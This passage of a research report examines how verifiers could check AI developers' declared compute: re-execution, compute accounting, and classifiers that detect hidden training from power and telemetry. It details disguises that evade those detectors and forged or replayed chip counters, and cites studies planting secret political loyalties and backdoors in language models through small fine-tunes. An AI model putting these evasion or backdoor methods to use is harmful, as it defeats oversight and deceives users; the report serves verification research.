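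Training the same model on 8.8 billion tokens would take about 190 chip-hours at full speed. If the training texts were about 1,000 tokens long, and each took as much computation to prove as one request, the proofs would take nearly two million chip-hours, about 10,000 times as much, even without covering the backward passes and weight updates. This estimate is very rough because it depends heavily on the length of a request, but it shows why the proposals for large models rely on re-execution.

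### Data slipped into a declared fine-tune

Suppose a developer declares a training run but secretly adds 250 documents meant to make the model loyal to the company. That number was enough to plant a backdoor in the experiment described in the first section. At 1,000 tokens each, the documents total 250,000 tokens. The smallest addition in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments was 100 times as large, at 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. Their results therefore give little reason to expect that a check with a tolerance would reveal the extra documents in a large pre-training run.

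The extra documents would make up a much larger share of the fine-tune's data, about 2.5%. More importantly, the verifier could feasibly repeat the entire run, since even at OPEN-1B's slowdown, a fine-tune of three chip-hours would take only about 20 chip-hours. If the developer had used exactly repeatable training, the extra documents would almost certainly change some of the weights, and the repeat would not match. Small runs are difficult to find in compute records, but a declared one is much easier to check completely than a large run.

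This hasn't been shown for a model of GPT-3's size. CertiSum's longest comparison between chip brands was 200 steps on a model with 8 billion weights, although a fine-tune on ten million tokens could be that short. The verifier would also have to confirm that the run started from the last declared weights and that the model in service has the weights the run produced. Otherwise the developer could submit an honest fine-tune for checking and serve a different model.

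But if the developer includes the 250 documents in the declared data, every repeat will match. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier also examine the data itself, by comparing its word statistics with those of ordinary text, tracing a sample to its sources, measuring how well an existing model predicts it, or having a capable model read it for signs of harmful intent. Ten million tokens are few enough for a model to read in full, but it would have to recognize what the documents were meant to teach, which is harder if its instructions don't specify whose interests to look for.

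## Adding up the compute

Even if every declared run passes its checks, the verifier has to show that the chips had little time for undeclared work. Compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues use the term, subtracts the compute that declared work accounts for from the total a cluster used, leaving an unaccounted remainder. If a cluster used 7.2 million chip-hours in a month and verified declarations account for 6.8 million, the remainder is 400,000. Premise 4 holds only if the verifier can bring the remainder close to zero.

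The total is the easier figure to get. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the power unit that feeds each server and protecting the meter with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. But the amount of computation an AI chip does in an hour varies with the workload, the hardware and the software, from under 1% to around 90% of its theoretical maximum.

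### An older meaning of the term

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, uses "compute accounting" in a simpler sense, to mean estimating how much compute one customer consumed. That estimate is an upper limit on the compute used by any single job the customer ran. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The customer can't have done more than 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a regulator can rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP without knowing what the chips were doing.

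Cloud companies already hold the records needed to add up compute. They bill by hardware type and hours of use, which customers can hardly falsify, and they monitor power draw and traffic between servers to keep the service running.

An upper limit is enough to check a rule about very large runs. It isn't enough to check a promise not to retrain, because almost any busy customer has used far more compute than a fine-tune needs. To check that promise, the verifier also has to work out how much of the compute the declared work accounts for.

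### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

The formula in the first section, 6 × N × D, counts the operations a training run requires if the chips do each one once. These are model FLOP. In practice, chips often repeat some of them. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of these takes a lot of memory, so training software often discards some and recalculates them later. Hardware FLOP include the repeated operations. Each count has its own measure of efficiency:

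model FLOP utilization (MFU) = model FLOP ÷ the FLOP the chips could have done at peak speed

hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) = hardware FLOP ÷ the FLOP the chips could have done at peak speed

Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. The declaration is accurate as a count of model FLOP. If the chips could have done 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, the model FLOP utilization (MFU) is 33% and the hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is 50%.

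A ratio of 1.5 is fairly high. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds 2 FLOP per weight and token to the usual 6, for a ratio of 1.33. Even at that ratio, an honest declaration would omit a quarter of the operations the chips performed. A verifier could allow for repeated operations, but if it allowed a ratio of 1.5 and the operator hadn't repeated any, the operator could hide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 16 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

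Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare total compute use with explained use. The verifier can count chip-hours and assume how efficiently the chips ran, infer the number of operations from power draw, or check whether each chip's measurements match the work it was supposed to be doing.

### Chip-hours at an assumed efficiency

To use chip-hours, the verifier converts the declared work into the time it should have taken:

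chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

The verifier can calculate the declared FLOP from the model and data, or count operations while it repeats parts of the run. It can test the chips' peak speed against reference chips, in case the manufacturer has understated it, but the assumed MFU is harder to verify.

In a hypothetical example, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips that can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour.

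| MFU achieved | MFU assumed | Chip-hours used | Chip-hours credited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 5.6 million | 6.9 million | 1.4 million free for secret use |
| 40% | 50% | 6.9 million | 5.6 million | 1.4 million that an honest operator can't explain |

In the first case, the spare chip-hours are enough for another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same efficiency, about eight times the compute used to train GPT-3. In the second case, an honest operator cannot account for a fifth of its chip-hours.

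Baker and colleagues prefer to assume a high MFU, which denies a dishonest operator this free time but causes more false alarms. To limit these, the verifier could base its assumption on what similar clusters have achieved, or on a theoretical model of the workload. It could also help the operator reach the assumed efficiency. That would mean giving technical help to a rival, although the operator might pay for it out of its savings. The gain would also be limited, since training runs already commonly reach an MFU of around 50%.

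Even a small error in the assumed efficiency leaves room for undisclosed training. If the true efficiency is 50% and the verifier assumes 49.5%, the operator has about 56,000 spare chip-hours, enough for roughly a third of GPT-3's training. A much more accurate estimate would be difficult because efficiency varies even within one run. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Timing a sample of the work in the trusted cluster wouldn't give an accurate enough figure either, because a few racks don't have the communication delays of thousands of chips working together.

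An operator might also discover a faster way to train and keep it secret. Each time it declared a later training run, it could then report the chip-hours the slower method would have needed and have some to spare. Baker and colleagues hope the faster method would change the power draw or network traffic enough for the verifier to notice.

### Operations inferred from power draw

Every operation uses energy, so the verifier could try to measure the computation itself:

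operations done = the sum over time of power draw × operations per joule

operations explained = declared model FLOP × (HFU ÷ MFU)

The strictest choice is to set the ratio of HFU to MFU to 1, which makes no allowance for repeated operations. This suits clusters that serve models, which normally don't recompute anything. In training, it would require developers to store every intermediate result, which would make training substantially less efficient. The verifier also can't reasonably combine a ratio of 1 with the highest MFU seen in practice, because developers often use recomputation to reach that MFU.

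Measuring a whole data center's power might take only a few standard meters. But the readings would include the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors, which the verifier would have to subtract. Measuring each AI chip separately avoids this problem but may require thousands of sensors and changes to the servers.

Even a perfect power reading from one chip is consistent with a wide range of compute, because the energy per operation depends on things a power meter doesn't record. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and the values being multiplied changed it by a factor of nearly 2. Clock speed, which they couldn't control, might add another factor of about 1.5.

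They then calculated how much hidden work an energy reading leaves possible. Expressed as a share of what the chip could do in the declared number format, the hidden work can't exceed the smaller of

[h × (r₁ − r₀) + b] ÷ m and (1 − h) × g

where

- h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work used
- r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation
- b is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for things other than computing, divided by the number of operations it could have done
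- m is the lowest energy a hidden operation could need
- g is how many times faster the chip could do hidden operations than declared ones.

The first expression is the energy limit. Its numerator is the energy that the verifier can't definitely assign to declared work, and dividing it by m gives the number of operations that energy could power. The second expression is the time limit, because hidden work has to fit into the capacity that declared work leaves free.

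For declared work with 16-bit numbers, r₁ is 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), r₀ is 1.10, b is about 0.13, m is 0.51 and g is 2. The worst case is when declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. Both limits then equal 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip can do some simpler arithmetic twice as fast.

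This bound is pessimistic because it sets every unknown at the value that most helps a dishonest operator, and a real workload may never combine all of these values. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ran pairs of honest and dishonest workloads that drew the same total energy. The dishonest ones included hidden work equal to 19% to 41% of the chip's capacity. So for a verifier that has only a power meter and the declared number format, the true limit on hidden work is between 41% and 116%.

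Knowing more narrows the gap. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it. The last column is a calculation that applies the same share to a cluster of 10,000 chips over 30 days.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share | Equivalent chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | 116% | 8.4 million |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 34% | 2.4 million |
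| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a measured part of a language model | 7.1% | 510,000 |
| The chips were active the whole time | 5.9% | 420,000 |

The figure in the second row depends on the verifier knowing the clock speed of the operator's chips. Without it, re-execution lowers the limit only to about 100%, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for a verifier to establish the clock speed. They also had to assume how closely measurements on the verifier's chips would match those on the operator's. Measurements on four A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, but with chips from different makers the 34% might rise to 54%.

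The condition in the third row makes the largest difference of those remaining, and it seems reasonable for secret training. The basic calculation uses 0.51 picojoules, a figure that comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Calculations from a real language model took at least 2.53 picojoules. But Kimpson and colleagues measured only two versions of one part of a model, so other useful work might need less energy.

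All these figures come from one type of chip and were read from its own energy counter, which a verifier wouldn't trust. Kimpson and colleagues offer no estimate for a whole data center. They also assume that the declared work took place, so the figures depend on premise 3. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to rely on power readings alone.

### Matching physical signatures

The verifier can avoid counting operations altogether. A workload produces a pattern of power draw or network traffic over time, called its signature. The calculation then becomes

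chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose measurements match the signature of a verified workload

Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier produce the signatures by running the declared workloads on its own hardware, which must be sufficiently similar to the operator's. In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, an inspector gets temporary access to the code and records measurements while the operator's chips run it. After that, the inspector relies on the measurements alone and needs the code again only if the measurements change.

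Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the version that uses the operator's chips and found no earlier study that had done so with external sensors. A current probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours in which the chip sat idle, trained a model with 168 million weights, served that model, or did other work. The detection software learned only from recordings of permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating answers). It then monitored recordings from a separate day, when the chip sometimes switched from serving to training for five seconds to four minutes. The software detected all 188 of these training episodes that could be scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

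If that performance held on a large cluster, the verifier could account for compute almost second by second. But at one false alarm per 8.8 chip-hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because one alarm is too few to estimate it and the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time. Inspectors couldn't investigate that many alarms, so they would have to ignore short ones and add the time to the remainder.

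The recordings also have to cover all permitted work. When Kimpson included only recordings of answer generation, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When the recordings came from a single day, the software flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. These false alarms are at least obvious, but if training gets into the recordings of permitted work, the software may miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. The verifier therefore has to control how the recordings are made and regularly test the system with known training.

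A developer that serves many models and updates them often would constantly need new recordings. Kimpson didn't test how quickly that burden grows, or whether the method works with several chips on one sensor. It is also unclear whether an operator could finish its declared work faster without changing the signature, which would again leave it with spare chip-hours.

### Idle chips, failed runs and experiments

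Any method has to account for chip-hours that produced no finished model. Idle time is the simplest case. If the operator cuts power to part of a cluster, a meter can confirm that those chips did nothing, which Scher and Thiergart consider easy to verify. But operators keep many chips switched on and waiting for work. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on how recently it had been busy. Their software wrongly flagged 0.1% of idle time on one day and 9% on the next. If a 10,000-chip cluster were idle a tenth of the time and the software flagged 9% of that, it would wrongly mark about 65,000 chip-hours as suspicious every month.

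Failures also use chip time. If each of the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run wasted ten minutes on every chip, including the restart and the work lost since the last checkpoint, the total would be 1.1 million chip-hours, or about 5% of the run. The operator can declare this time, but the verifier can't check it in the usual way, because a segment that crashed has no later checkpoint to compare with. A log of hashes from the steps before the crash would help. Without one, the verifier has to allow for failures it can't check, and a dishonest operator could overstate them.

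The developer also has to declare any abandoned runs, but the verifier can check them in the usual way if they left checkpoints.

Experiments are probably a greater problem. Researchers try out many designs, often in code that they haven't made efficient. If a verifier assumes an MFU of 50%, an experiment that runs at 5% will take ten times as many chip-hours as the verifier expects. If experiments like this made up 10% of a cluster's chip-hours, the verifier would fail to explain 9% of the total, even if the developer's declarations were perfect. The verifier could assume a lower MFU for experiments, but developers would then gain from labeling ordinary work as experimental. Re-executing a random sample of experiments and measuring their running time would be safer. Most experiments are small enough to repeat in full, but the developer would have to keep complete records of work that it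 might otherwise delete the next day.

### Customers' confidential jobs

On a cluster that a cloud company rents out, much of the work belongs to customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that cloud companies typically can't, by design, inspect or keep a customer's code and data. The company can tell the verifier that a customer used 500 chips for a week, but not whether that work was training. If the customer won't cooperate, all 84,000 chip-hours go into the remainder.

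Customers could make their own declarations and have them checked in a trusted cluster, or let the guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose confirm a job's total FLOP. Cloud companies could require one or the other from customers who rent chips in a monitored cluster, and send those who refuse to a separate cluster. This would keep unverified jobs out of the monitored cluster's accounts, but the verifier would learn little about the separate cluster.

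The verifier may also be able to rule out some kinds of work without knowing what a job is. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. A group could still serve models that produce text, but it couldn't efficiently take part in a training run across thousands of chips. Neither recomputation nor a wrong guess about MFU affects this approach. However, 128 chips supply about 92,000 chip-hours a month, so the limit wouldn't prevent a fine-tune inside one group.

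### Non-AI work

AI chips also run simulations, graphics and other programs unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues' first suggestion is to keep such programs off the chips. The operator could move the work to ordinary processors, or do the same task with a neural network and declare it as AI work.

Where that isn't practical, the verifier needs other evidence. For work that isn't sensitive, the verifier can read the code and look at the results. For sensitive work, it could repeat parts of the program in a trusted cluster, as it would for training, or infer from how data moves that the program isn't AI.

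Cryptocurrency mining is an unusually easy case because miners already produce proof of their work. They hash slightly different versions of a message until one of the hashes starts with a certain number of zeros. Finding a hash that starts with 40 binary zeros takes about 1.1 trillion attempts on average, but anyone can check the result with a single calculation. A collection of such hashes therefore shows roughly how much computing the miner did, but scientific simulations produce no equivalent proof.

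Signature matching treats undeclared non-AI work like any other departure from the declaration. In Kimpson's test, the alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that such work was running. That is correct if operators must declare everything, but an operator who forgets to declare a climate model will look much the same as one who is secretly training an AI model.

### How small the remainder could be

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of compute accounting as "medium" and estimated that it would take less than a year to design and put in place. "Medium" means that it needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. They mentioned the gap between the operations declared and those the chips actually performed as a particular difficulty, and expected Baker and colleagues' work to help with it.

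The rating assumes political support on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their ratings. The timetable also looks inconsistent with their other estimates. They estimate that partial re-execution will be ready in one to five years, so accounting that depends on it can't be ready in less than a year.

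Two years later, there still seems to be no published attempt to account for all the compute of a working AI cluster. The rating could still be right, because it assumes far more effort than governments have made. But the 2026 experiments were on single chips, and Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable MFU, and the signature that goes with it, as an unsolved problem.

For a cluster that spends most of its time on a few large declared runs, a remainder of 5% to 10% seems a plausible target with current methods, though this is an estimate rather than a measured result. The best case for power readings was 5.9%, training speed can vary by a percent or two within a day, and lost time after failures could add several percent. Reaching even 10% would require re-execution, reliable records of failures and some way to confirm clock speeds. The remainder would be much larger for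 a cluster full of experiments and confidential jobs. Signature matching might eventually bring it below 1%, but only if the results from one chip also hold for thousands.

For 10,000 chips over 30 days, 5% to 10% is 360,000 to 720,000 chip-hours. At an MFU of 40%, that is enough to train GPT-3 between one and a half and just over three times. Even with a remainder of this size, the accounting would still rule out the violations that Baker and colleagues have in mind, because those need thousands of chips and 10% of this cluster is only 1,000. On a site with 200,000 chips, however, a remainder of just 1% is equivalent to 2,000 chips running around the clock, which is enough for the kind of run that compute accounting is supposed to rule out.

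## Telling training from other work by power use and other measurements

Unexplained chip-hours matter less if the verifier can show that the chips weren't training at the time. Workload classification tries to infer from measurements such as power draw whether a chip is training, serving a model or doing something else, without anyone seeing the code or data. It only has to recognize training in general, whereas signature matching has to recognize a particular declared job. It can't tell a secret training run from a declared one, so it mainly helps with chips that are supposed to be serving models, running other programs or sitting idle.

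### What a backward pass leaves behind

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) starts from the fact that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Training on a text should therefore use about three times as much energy as a forward pass alone, or about twice as much for LoRA. A developer can spread the energy use over a longer period or train on less text, but can't skip the backward pass.

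A meter measures energy, but the verifier doesn't know how much text the chip processed. A chip serving users can use as much energy as one that is training if it processes three times as much text. Energy per operation also varies widely, as Kimpson and colleagues found on the A100. Total energy can't identify training by itself, so classifiers rely largely on how the measurements change over time.

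Training repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) find that the update is the most recognizable part. It mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw drops briefly. Training also needs memory for gradients and intermediate results, and chips that train a model together exchange data in every cycle. A chip generating answers has no backward pass or update, and its changing mix of requests makes a steady rhythm less likely.

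A single snapshot of these quantities isn't enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training setups on an H100 and calculated how many operations each performed per byte moved from memory. For 101 of them, the figure fell within the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt, for example, keeps the chip's arithmetic units about as busy as training does.

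### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report: power draw, temperature, two measures of how busy the chip is, memory in use, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer. They recorded these readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to data center chips such as the H100 and B200. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were serving. The other 185 included simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

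The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers for each, such as average power, the rise in memory use, and whether the power draw repeated at regular intervals. They classified the windows with a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts a window through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the trees then vote on the answer.

The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of windows from runs left out of its training data. It recognized 98.9% of those from AI training and mislabeled 3.06% of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well. These results cover nearly all the runs, including disguised training, but the classifier had usually learned from other runs with the same disguise.

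Rahman and Tajdari propose a two-stage version for deployment that first decides whether the work is AI and then whether it is training. The second stage uses patterns in power and memory use over time and ignores their absolute levels, so its success would be little evidence for or against the energy argument.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the nine chip models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was always at least 99.4%. But many of the same programs had probably run on the other eight, so this mostly tests new chips rather than new kinds of work. In a related study on a single chip, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, software that had learned only from Llama training runs recognized training of Qwen models, a different family. BERT, an older type of language model, was a borderline case.

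### Overhead and privacy

Taking these nine readings doesn't noticeably slow the chip, but more detailed measurements can. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that programmers normally run to find out why code is slow. Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. That would rule out continuous monitoring. They also report that the tool identified types of serving work with 87% to 93% accuracy, but this is a different task from recognizing training, so the accuracy figures aren't comparable.

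Rahman and Tajdari also describe their method as private because it never reads the weights, data or training settings, but its readings can still reveal something about the model. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) took seven similar readings from one-minute samples of 3,430 jobs and used them to tell 26 types of neural network apart with up to 93% accuracy. A developer that considers its model's design a secret might object to a rival receiving such data. All the jobs were training runs, so the study doesn't show whether the readings distinguish training from serving.

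Faster sensors could reveal more about the model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical signals. Gargiulo and Kulp's own classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 readings, so a verifier could probably record at the lower rate and learn less about the model.

### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to defeat their own classifier in five rounds of tests. In each round they designed new disguises for training, then retrained the classifier on recordings of them. To test it against a disguise the verifier hadn't thought of, they left one kind out when training the classifier, then tested it on that kind. The table gives the share of disguised training the classifier detected.

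| Kind of disguise | Trained without any disguises | Trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Less memory use, or imitation of non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Training mixed with serving | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Training spread over several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

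The average across the kinds of disguise in the right-hand column is 92.2%, or 95.2% without the last row. The worst case matters more, because a developer can choose whichever disguise works best. Without knowledge of the classifier, the worst case was 59%. It fell to 43%, for a disguised form of LoRA, when the classifier was known.

Once Rahman and Tajdari had trained the classifier on a particular disguise, it detected all further examples of that disguise in their tests. A verifier would therefore benefit from collecting as many disguises as possible. It should also keep its classifier secret, because some disguises designed with knowledge of the fourth-round classifier escaped it up to 94% of the time before it was retrained.

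Disguising training also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that hiding a frontier-scale run this way would be uneconomic, which seems right. But the slowdown hardly matters for a small run, since even a 69% reduction in speed would only lengthen a fine-tune from three chip-hours to about ten.

Some disguises may also show up in the power used by the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a plug-in power meter and found that several disguises gave its main processor a lot of extra work. The power used outside the AI chip rose from about 70 or 80 watts to around 200. A meter on the server would record this increase, which the chip's own readings leave out.

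### Forged readings and outside sensors

These results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the company runs the software that takes the readings and the customer can't change it. But a developer that owns its chips controls that software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that the owner of a current chip can reset, forge or suppress its counters, and could replay readings from an earlier day when the chip really was serving a model. Rahman and Tajdari would protect the readings with secure boot, signatures and a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, but existing chips have a poor record on this kind of security.

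The verifier could attach its own sensor instead. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that weren't in its training data. The owner can't use software to forge the probe's readings, but the verifier would have to protect the probe from tampering.

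LoRA was again the hardest to detect. A classifier trained on three of the four disguises and tested on the one left out detected only 48% to 88% of disguised LoRA (a 95% interval), compared with at least 99% of each of the others. LoRA changes far fewer weights, so the update is shorter and leaves less of a trace. Adding a rule that looks for the drop in power during an update raised detection to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would handle an entirely new disguise.

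*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes metering a whole site, which would avoid having to install and guard probes on thousands of chips. In a large training run, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls. The detection software tracks this cycle as its speed drifts. With at least two readings a second, it detected 96% or more of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. One disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but it raised the compute needed for the same training result by 93% to 267%.

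Those results come from simulated power data, and the simulation left out energy storage large enough to smooth the site's power draw completely. A more basic problem for detecting small runs is that the software is designed to find one run that dominates the site and to ignore smaller ones. The simulated site always has four small training runs and four fine-tunes in the background, even when the correct answer is "no training". Each fine-tune gets 1.25% of the site's peak power, equivalent to about 125 chips on a site with 10,000.

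Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the chip nor the server around it can be trusted. Their verifier sends the chip puzzles at random times and measures how long it takes to answer. Some puzzles require many parallel calculations, some a long sequence of steps, and others the matrix multiplication that AI chips are built for. Another test checks whether certain data is in the chip's memory by timing the response, since fetching the data from elsewhere takes longer. If the chip is busy with other work, its answers should be late. On-time answers could help confirm that a chip is idle, but a late answer wouldn't show whether the other work was training. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators of use rather than proof. The puzzles also use power and chip time.

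### False alarms among 100,000 chips

With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,060 chips in any one 30-second window on a site with 100,000 chips and no training. In the earlier example, it would wrongly mark about 12,000 of the 400,000 unexplained chip-hours as training.

Most flags in Rahman and Tajdari's tests were correct because more than half of their data came from training. If 100 of the 100,000 chips were secretly training, the classifier would flag about 99 of them, along with 3,057 others, so only about one flag in 32 would be correct.

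Repeated readings could solve this if the errors were independent. The chance of three false flags in a row would be 0.0306³, or about 0.003%, which is three chips in 100,000. Across 100,000 chips, there would still be about 2,750 false alarms a day. If the verifier waited for six flags in a row, which would take three minutes, there would be one false alarm every 25 days on average, and the rule would still catch about 94% of training that lasted that long.

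The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a chip often runs the same program for hours. If 3% of the chips run a program that the classifier mistakes for training, the classifier will keep flagging the same 3,060 chips however long the verifier waits.

Kimpson found an example of this when he ran two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifier on his own recordings from an H200. The version trained on disguises mislabeled every window of prompt processing as training. The version trained without them made this mistake in only 2.4% of those windows, but it completely missed one run in which training took place alongside serving. A verifier could not have predicted these results from either version's training data.

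He also trained a classifier of the same type on his own recordings and had it raise an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked like training. It raised no false alarms in more than eight hours of idle time, but three in half an hour of generating answers. At that rate, 10,000 chips generating answers would produce about 63,000 false alarms an hour. Three alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they show that requiring several flagged windows didn't eliminate false alarms.

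The same training run can also be missed repeatedly. In the simulated site, the most effective disguise left at least 27% of five-minute periods detectable, yet up to 13% of runs escaped detection for a whole day. If errors were independent, practically every run would have been detected in at least one of the day's 288 periods. The difference is partly due to the day-long test's stricter limit on false alarms, but some runs were presumably also hard to detect throughout.

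I think the best response to recurring false alarms is to investigate programs rather than individual chips. If one serving program sets off 3,000 alarms, the verifier can check it once in a trusted cluster and add recordings of it to the classifier's training data. Rahman and Tajdari similarly added more recordings of honest serving in their fifth round. The number of investigations would then depend mainly on how many different programs the developer runs. Each addition could also make the classifier less sensitive to training that resembles the approved program, so the verifier would have to retest the classifier on known and disguised training.

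### Tests on at most eight chips

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, all in a single server. The largest model they trained had 70 billion weights, less than half as many as GPT-3. They expect bigger runs to remain easy to recognize because the chips have to exchange so much data. This is plausible because the classifier did better on several chips than on one, but nobody has tested it with these readings on a large cluster.

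Eight chips is a realistic number for a small retraining run, which needs only a single server. The bigger gap is that the tests of honest work didn't include servers handling many users at once or programs that prepare large datasets, both common in real data centers. The false-positive rate there could be much higher or lower than 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari also tested only Nvidia chips released since 2020 and didn't try disguises that use specially written low-level code.

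### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because much of the work is generating answers, which is the same as serving a model. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes about 6, so generation accounts for roughly a quarter of the compute if the developer trains once on everything the model generates. If the developer discards three-quarters of the text, the share rises to about 57%.

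Generation's share of chip time is probably larger, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. If chips reach 5% of their peak speed when generating and 40% when training, generation would take about 73% of the chip-hours, even if the developer discards none of the generated text. These efficiencies are assumptions, and the real share will vary from run to run.

The experiments don't show how well classifiers handle reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs included only ordinary supervised training, LoRA and disguised runs. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and Kimpson's don't include any reinforcement learning either.

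The closest tests mixed training with serving. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 87% of cases of one such disguise and all cases of another, though it had not been trained on either. Kimpson's signature check also did well on these mixtures. A verifier would therefore have a reasonable chance of noticing weight updates if the same chips also generated the answers.

A developer can also use separate chips to generate answers and to update the weights. The chips that generate answers do no training, so a perfect classifier would label them as serving. In the example above, it would identify only 27% of the run's chip-hours as training. That would still reveal the run if the verifier monitored the chips that update the weights. If those chips were at an unregistered site, the monitored cluster would appear to be only serving, and the verifier would have to detect the generated text leaving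 the building.

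## Retraining too small for compute records to show

The amount of compute that can go unexplained depends on what the developer promised. Records that leave thousands of chip-hours unexplained can still be enough to verify that the developer did not train a new frontier model. They may not be enough to verify that it left an existing model's behavior unchanged, because a few hours of fine-tuning on one chip can change that behavior.

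### How little training it takes

The most direct evidence comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They gave a secret loyalty to three versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models were meant to encourage users who held extreme views to act on them if doing so would benefit a particular politician, and to behave as ordinary assistants with everyone else.

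The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for each model on 60,237 artificial conversations, going through the set about 1.35 times. Some conversations demonstrated the loyalty. In the others, either the user's views weren't extreme or a different politician stood to gain, and the model refused to help. In new conversations meant to trigger the loyalty, each of the three models showed it about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians and at most 2.5% of those where the user's views weren't extreme.

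A cruder change needed far fewer examples. After training on 896 examples, the 7-billion-weight model always answered one odd sentence with a declaration of love for the politician. For a while it also made the declaration in up to 21% of other conversations, but that had fallen to 1% by 16,000 examples.

Mixing the loyal conversations into harmless ones didn't prevent the loyalty. When loyal conversations made up between about 3% and 12.5% of the training data, the model still showed the loyalty 56% to 65% of the time. Lamerton and Roger kept the number of loyal examples roughly constant, so the total number seems to matter more than the share. The experiment with 250 poisoned documents also suggests this.

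There is less evidence on refusals. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 3 and 7 billion weights on 500 examples of harmful question answering. They could detect a change in the models' output within the first pass through the data, which is about 16 updates, but they didn't measure how often the models then answered harmful requests. On values more generally, Lamerton and Roger cite research in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models broadly misaligned.

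The table gives rough estimates of the compute, assuming 1,000 tokens per example, 4 FLOP per weight per token for LoRA, and a chip running at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

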